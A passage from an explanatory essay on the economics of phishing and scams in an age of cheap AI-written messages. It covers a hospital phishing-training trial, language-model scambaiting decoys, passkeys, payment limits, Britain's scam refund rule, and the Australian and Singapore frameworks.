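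The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of roughly 3,950 and, over eight months in 2023, sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. People in the control group who clicked on the link saw an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. The hospital also varied the order of the emails, so that a run of easy ones wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

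The control group's click rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails. The trained groups' rate was 1.7 percentage points lower, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. In the earlier profit example, a batch of 10,000 automated emails earned $2,790 when 2.35% of clicks led to money. One-eighth fewer clicks would reduce that to about $2,400.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about holiday policy. An attacker can therefore gain many more clicks by trying a few different stories than training prevents. Training also does little to stop attackers who need only one click to get into a network. If ten people got an average email, the chance that at least one would click would be about 77% in the control group and about 72% with training.

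The effect was small partly because most people did not see the training in a given month. Only staff who clicked were sent to it, typically about 10% each month, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and people formally completed the training less than 24% of the time.

People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed the plain-text training did worse afterwards.

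The hospital also requires all staff to take an annual security course, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation found no benefit from training people after they clicked, and some sign of harm. A smaller follow-up found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for people who kept clicking. Reminding people that phishing exists may account for most of the benefit.

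These trials measured clicks, but training could still be worthwhile if it gets people to report phishing quickly, because security staff can then delete the same email from other inboxes. That is harder when every recipient gets a different email.

### Scambaiting when software does the talking

Scambaiters pose as victims and keep scammers talking. Many do it to waste the scammer's time, which made sense when a person had to write every reply. A typical conversation might take seven messages from the scammer. At three minutes each and $20 an hour, those messages cost the scammer $7 in labour. If a model writes them for 0.2 cents each, they cost only 1.4 cents.

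The account where the scammer wants the money sent is worth much more. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that tries to obtain the details of these accounts. Over five months, it used ChatGPT to write to 2,638 known scammer email addresses. A person checked every message before it was sent and, in the last part of the trial, could also edit it.

Scammers replied in 1,285 cases (48.7%), and in 466 (17.7% of all attempts) they revealed a money mule's account. (The researchers report a rate of about 32% among scammers who replied, but their counts give 36%.) Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days. When people could edit the messages, the success rate hardly changed, but the average time to a disclosure fell from 8.9 days to 3.8.

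The system sent about 20 messages for each disclosure. If checking a message takes a minute at $20 an hour, a disclosure costs about $7 in labour. If the bank closes every disclosed account and the scammer has to pay $500 for each replacement, as in the earlier example, the average decoy conversation costs the scammer $88, over 6,000 times as much as the wasted messages. Siadati and colleagues say the operators passed the details to financial institutions, but they don't report how many accounts the banks closed or how many of the 466 disclosures repeated an account the operators already had.

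Decoys would have to be fairly common to affect most scammers. If 1% of a scammer's conversations were with decoys, the lost accounts would add about 88 cents to the average cost of a conversation. This would raise p* for the $35 marketplace scam from 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 39, but p* for the four-week romance scam would rise only from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 1,600. Decoys in the field trial contacted scammers directly, whereas decoys for these scams would have to get scammers to pick them.

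Satyam and colleagues modelled scammers who know about the decoys and try to spot them. In their simulations, the scammer decides after each message whether to continue, and reveals an account only late in the conversation. Scamming stopped being profitable when decoys made up between 55% and 60% of the scammer's contacts. The number of accounts revealed peaked at around 45%, because above that share scammers gave up on too many conversations.

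The 55–60% threshold depends on the cost of conversation. In the model, the scammer loses 5 units for each turn with a decoy and gains 100 from a successful scam. If a successful scam brings in $35, each turn costs $1.75, hundreds of times what a language model costs. If conversation were cheaper, it would take even more decoys to make scamming unprofitable through wasted time alone. The scammer also has only 50 accounts and can't replace lost ones, so it's not surprising that the accounts ran out in every simulated campaign.

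Cheaper conversations also made the simulated scammers less careful. When Satyam and colleagues cut the cost of each turn to an eighth, scammers stayed in conversations longer, and the share of decoys who obtained an account rose from 22% to 32%. The scammers' average profit per conversation also rose by more than a third, but they used up their 50 accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758.

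The researchers conclude that decoys gain the advantage if both sides improve at the same pace. But in their "equal pace" series, the decoys' realism rises from 0 to 0.75 while the scammer's ability to detect them rises only from 0 to 0.5. Nobody knows how these two scales compare in practice, so the result is weak evidence about which side would win.

Scammers can also dilute the decoys by contacting more people. When the simulated scammer had eight times as many contacts and the number of decoys stayed the same, it got through almost four times as many conversations before its accounts ran out, and earned nearly twice as much from each. The number of decoys therefore has to grow with the number of people scammers contact. That would be cheap if software could run the decoys alone, but expensive if a person has to approve every message, as in the field trial.

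## Defences that make a success worth less

Filters work less well when every message is different, but the attacker still has to get into an account or persuade somebody to send money. Defences at that stage mostly lower L, the loss, or w, the share of it that the attacker keeps. For example, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for a day because of the payment itself, whether a person or a model wrote the message behind it.

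Halving either w or L doubles the success rate the attacker needs, p* = (g + s) / (w × L). In the table, each victim loses $1,000.

| Cost of an attempt | Share the attacker keeps (w) | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | All | 1 in 2,500 |
| 4 cents | All | 1 in 25,000 |
| 4 cents | Half | 1 in 12,500 |
| 4 cents | A tenth | 1 in 2,500 |

Cutting the value of a success, w, to a tenth offsets a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt. The cost of personalised emails has fallen much further, and offsetting that would mean taking away nearly all of the attacker's income.

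Defenders only need to push p*, the break-even success rate, above the success rate that attackers achieve. In the earlier profit example, 10,000 automated emails cost $400 and brought in about $3,200 at the middle marketing rate. That campaign would lose money if the attacker kept less than an eighth of that revenue.

### Why a fake site can't collect a passkey

A one-time code, the six digits that a bank texts to a customer, proves only that somebody knows the digits. A fake site can collect the password and the code and pass both to the real bank within seconds, and the bank lets the attacker in because the code is correct.

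A passkey replaces the password with two long numbers, a public key and a private key:

1. When the customer registers, their phone or computer creates both keys. It gives the bank the public key and stores the private key with the bank's web address.
2. At each login, the bank's site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser checks the address of the site that sent the challenge, and the device looks for a passkey with that address.
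4. If it has one, the customer unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. The device then uses the private key to sign the challenge, which produces a number that nobody could produce without that key.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site has a different address, so the login fails at step 3. The fake site could request a real challenge from the bank and pass it on, but the browser would still use the address of the page the customer is on. The signed data also includes that address, so the bank would reject a signature made for another site. A caller can't talk the customer into reading out the private key, because the device never displays it.

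(Strictly, a passkey lowers p, not w or L.)

Attackers can still bypass the login. After a customer logs in, the site gives the browser a token so that the customer doesn't have to log in again on every page. Malicious software can copy that token, and whoever has it may get in without a passkey. Banks can make stolen tokens less useful by letting them expire quickly and asking for the passkey again before a transfer.

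Attackers can also break in through account recovery. Banks need a way to let customers who lose their phones back into their accounts. If a text message is enough to reset the account, an attacker will try to get that message. They can also use a fake site to tell customers that passkeys aren't working today and ask for their old password. This works if the bank still accepts the password.

Passkeys don't prevent fraud when customers make the payment themselves. The victim of a fake investment logs in with their own passkey and sends the money. British victims lost £576.4 million in 2025 through payments they made themselves, Seers reported for Reuters. This was about 45% of the fraud losses banks recorded. Much of the rest involved stolen card details, which passkeys for bank logins don't protect either.

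### Limits on what one person can pay

A company can make a successful attack worth less by limiting what each employee's account can do. Somebody who only checks invoices doesn't need the power to pay them, and the company can require a second person to approve large payments. Limiting accounts also limits extortion, because an intruder who gets into one employee's account can steal only the files that employee can open.

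Daily transfer limits help most against a thief who has to empty an account before the owner notices. They do less against slow scams, because the scammer can take the money in instalments. UK Finance (2026) says that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening.

A call-back rule protects against emails from a fake boss or supplier. When an email asks for an urgent transfer or gives new bank details, the employee phones the sender on a number the company already had, because the attacker may answer a number given in the email. The rule also works against incoming calls that use a cloned voice, because the attacker would have to take over the supplier's phone line to answer the return call.

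If a company makes 20 of these calls a month, each call takes ten minutes and labour costs £15 an hour, the calls cost £600 a year. British victims of fraud by someone posing as their boss lost £28,400 on average in 2025, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 47 years.

### Name checks, delays and mule accounts

A payee-name check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if the two differ. It works well when a criminal poses as the customer's builder and sends "new" bank details, but less well when the victim trusts the scammer, who can explain that the account belongs to a colleague. Britain's largest banks have run these checks since 2020, and they soon covered around 90% of transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

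Delaying an unusual transfer gives the owner of a stolen account time to notice the theft. It also gives the bank time to phone a customer who may be talking to a scammer. Bank staff described such calls to Frontier Economics as "breaking the spell". Even a short delay could defeat a fake hostage call.

Receiving banks can look for money mules, whose accounts typically take in money from strangers and send it on within minutes. Suppose a mule account costs a gang $500. If it passes on $5,000 before the bank closes it, the cost is 10% of the takings. If it passes on only $1,000, the cost is half the takings, so w falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and p* rises by 80%. Scambaiters can help by reporting the accounts that scammers give them.

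Money is much harder to recover once it has left the victim's account. In the first year of Britain's refund rule, the firms that sent the payments recovered only 16% of the money that qualified for a refund. If the attacker would otherwise have kept everything, losing 16% raises p*, the success rate at which an attempt breaks even, by 19%.

### What Britain's refund rule did

How much banks spend on these checks depends partly on who pays when a check fails. Under an earlier voluntary code, member firms refunded 68% of what their customers lost to scams in 2023, while most other firms refunded 17%. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

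Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required the sending and receiving firms to split a defrauded customer's refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. A firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund customers who took too little care. Neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

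If the bank refunds a victim £1,000 and the thief keeps the original £1,000, the value of a success, w, hasn't changed. The refund rule hurts attackers only by giving firms a reason to stop payments and close mule accounts. A firm whose accounts received £1 million in refundable scam payments used to lose nothing and now owes £500,000.

Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the regulator, found that the value of scam transfers was about 21%, or £73 million, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116. Scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as selling goods that never arrive.

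Cheaper attempts should produce more small scams, so the rise in small scams is consistent with fraudsters reaching new victims. But there were also signs that fraudsters were asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one. The reimbursement rule gives banks little reason to stop the smallest scams, because a bank that makes customers bear the first £100 of a loss pays nothing when someone loses £35 on a patio set.

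The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures tend to do better the next time. But chance alone is unlikely to have at least halved the rate at all five.

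UK Finance, which represents the banks, objects that its own figures show losses from this kind of fraud rising 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim made the payment. A claim closed in 2025 may concern a payment from 2023, so both sets of figures can be right.

To keep the comparison fair, Frontier Economics included only losses that victims reported within six months. Evidence from a company that represents fraud victims suggests that victims take up to 18 months on average to report investment scams. The 21% fall is therefore good evidence about scams that people discover quickly, but weak evidence about slow ones such as romance-baiting.

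Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Which? points to a sharp increase in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank.

### Costs, careless customers and delayed payments

Firms spent an estimated £44–56 million a year on extra fraud prevention and paperwork. Their total spending on refunds didn't change, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million leaves a benefit of £17–29 million a year.

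That estimate depends on what it includes. Frontier Economics also tried adding £18 million for slow scams that victims had yet to report, and subtracting the £39 million rise in losses on payments abroad. The result was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These sums treat the whole fall in fraud as an effect of the rule, but they leave out the victims' distress and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented. In money alone, the rule may have done little better than break even in its first year.

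Another objection is that people who expect a refund will be careless. There is little sign of this so far. PSR (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer hadn't taken enough care. However, firms told Frontier Economics that this exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, so it can't have made most people careless by then. The objection could become stronger as more people learn about the rule.

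False claims look rare too. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they had established that the customer was lying, although a few suspected the true number was rising.

Checks also delay honest payments. At a fraud rate of £116 per £1 million of payments, a bank that held the riskiest 1% of its payments by value and caught half the fraud would delay about £170 of honest payments for every £1 of fraud it stopped. For most people a delay is a nuisance, but it can be serious for somebody buying a house that day. Frontier Economics found more friction, mostly on riskier payments such as those to crypto exchanges, and no clear evidence that people used bank transfers less.

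The banks complain mainly that they have to pay for scams that start on social media or by phone. The British rule does not require the companies that carried a scam to reimburse the victim, so it gives them no financial reason to remove scams.

### Australia and Singapore

Australia plans to share the responsibility more widely. Its Scams Prevention Framework will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million per breach. Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the financial regulator ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* page, and more should follow by the end of that year. There are no results yet.

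Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, firms will generally owe victims compensation only if they broke their duties, and those that did will split it equally. The Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, because investigating a small loss can cost more than the loss.

SBS's *New plan to get up to $3,000 back* reports critics' fears that this proposal would encourage low-level scams, while National Seniors Australia called the threshold too low compared with Britain's £85,000. Automatic refunds make firms pay for small losses that nobody would otherwise investigate, which is a clear advantage when conversations cost scammers so little that small losses become profitable. But they also make false claims easier, so their value depends heavily on how carefully firms verify each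 loss.

Australian victims already have some ways to challenge a bank. Since March 2026, the country's financial ombudsman has been able to examine the role of the bank that received the money (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). The ombudsman received 6,706 scam complaints in 2025–26, 12% more than the year before.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has been in force since 16 December 2024. According to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024), it gives banks and phone companies specific duties and expects them to compensate victims when they breach those duties. A bank that has met all its duties owes nothing, so it has a strong reason to meet them but less reason to do more.

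The framework also covers only phishing, so it does not help someone who willingly pays into a fake investment. Scams in which victims make the transfer themselves have become more common in recent months, according to CNA's *Victor Lye on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026).

In September 2026, Singapore's parliament passed a law that lets police order banks and phone companies to share information and disable scam accounts. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that some members worried that innocent people could lose access to their accounts. Losing a bank account can stop someone receiving wages or paying rent, which is much worse than waiting a day for one transfer. The government promised quick reviews.

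In early 2027, Singapore's central bank will also begin studying a shared AI system to detect suspicious payments across banks, according to Zaidi (2026), in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*. One bank may see only an ordinary payment arriving and leaving, but several banks sharing data could follow the money through a chain of mule accounts. In Britain, firms told Frontier Economics that attempts to make such sharing compulsory had stalled.

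### When the money moves to cryptocurrency

In Britain, scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The increase began before the refund rule, so the rule can't be the only cause.

A victim often sends money to their own account at an exchange, buys coins and sends them to the scammer. The first transfer passes the payee-name check because the exchange account belongs to the victim, and the second doesn't go through a bank.

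The bank can still delay the first transfer, and the exchange can refuse to send coins to addresses that others have reported. The 2018 sextortion spammers reused their payment addresses, so a shared list of reported addresses could have blocked many payments. But new addresses are free, and a scammer who gave each target a different one would make the list nearly useless.

Some cryptocurrency issuers can freeze coins after a victim has paid. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers such as Tether can stop an address from moving its coins. Bitcoin has no issuer, so police have to obtain the private key that controls the coins or find the coins at a cooperative exchange. A scammer who quickly swaps stablecoins for bitcoin can avoid a freeze.

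American authorities have made some large seizures. In June 2025 the Justice Department asked a court to order the forfeiture of about $225 million in cryptocurrency that it linked to investment scams. That sum is less than 3% of the investment fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. If seizures took 3% of scammers' income every year, p* would rise by about 3%.

In October 2025, the US Justice Department sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin that it linked to the head of a Cambodian business group, whom it accused of running scam compounds. The group denied wrongdoing. The coins had accumulated over years while bitcoin's price rose enormously, so the $15 billion can't be compared with one year's takings. A seizure like that could ruin one organisation and pay back some victims, but it does less to deter a small gang that spends its income within weeks.

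### Harms with no payment to stop

Banks have no payment to block when somebody is radicalised by propaganda and decides to attack people. They can cut off an organised group's funds, but a movement that produces propaganda for pennies needs very little money. Passkeys help slightly by making it harder for propagandists to steal accounts that already have an audience.

Paper mills take payments, but a researcher who buys a place on an author list wants the payment to go through and won't ask the bank for a refund. Card companies could refuse to deal with known mills, much as researchers proposed for the banks that process payments for spam sales, but a mill can disguise its fee as a charge for editing.

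The closest equivalent to lowering L would be to make a publication worth less to the person buying it. If a university promoted people after reading three of their papers closely, instead of counting thirty, they would have much less reason to buy a fake one. Committees would have to spend many more hours on each decision, and the fake papers already published would remain in the literature.
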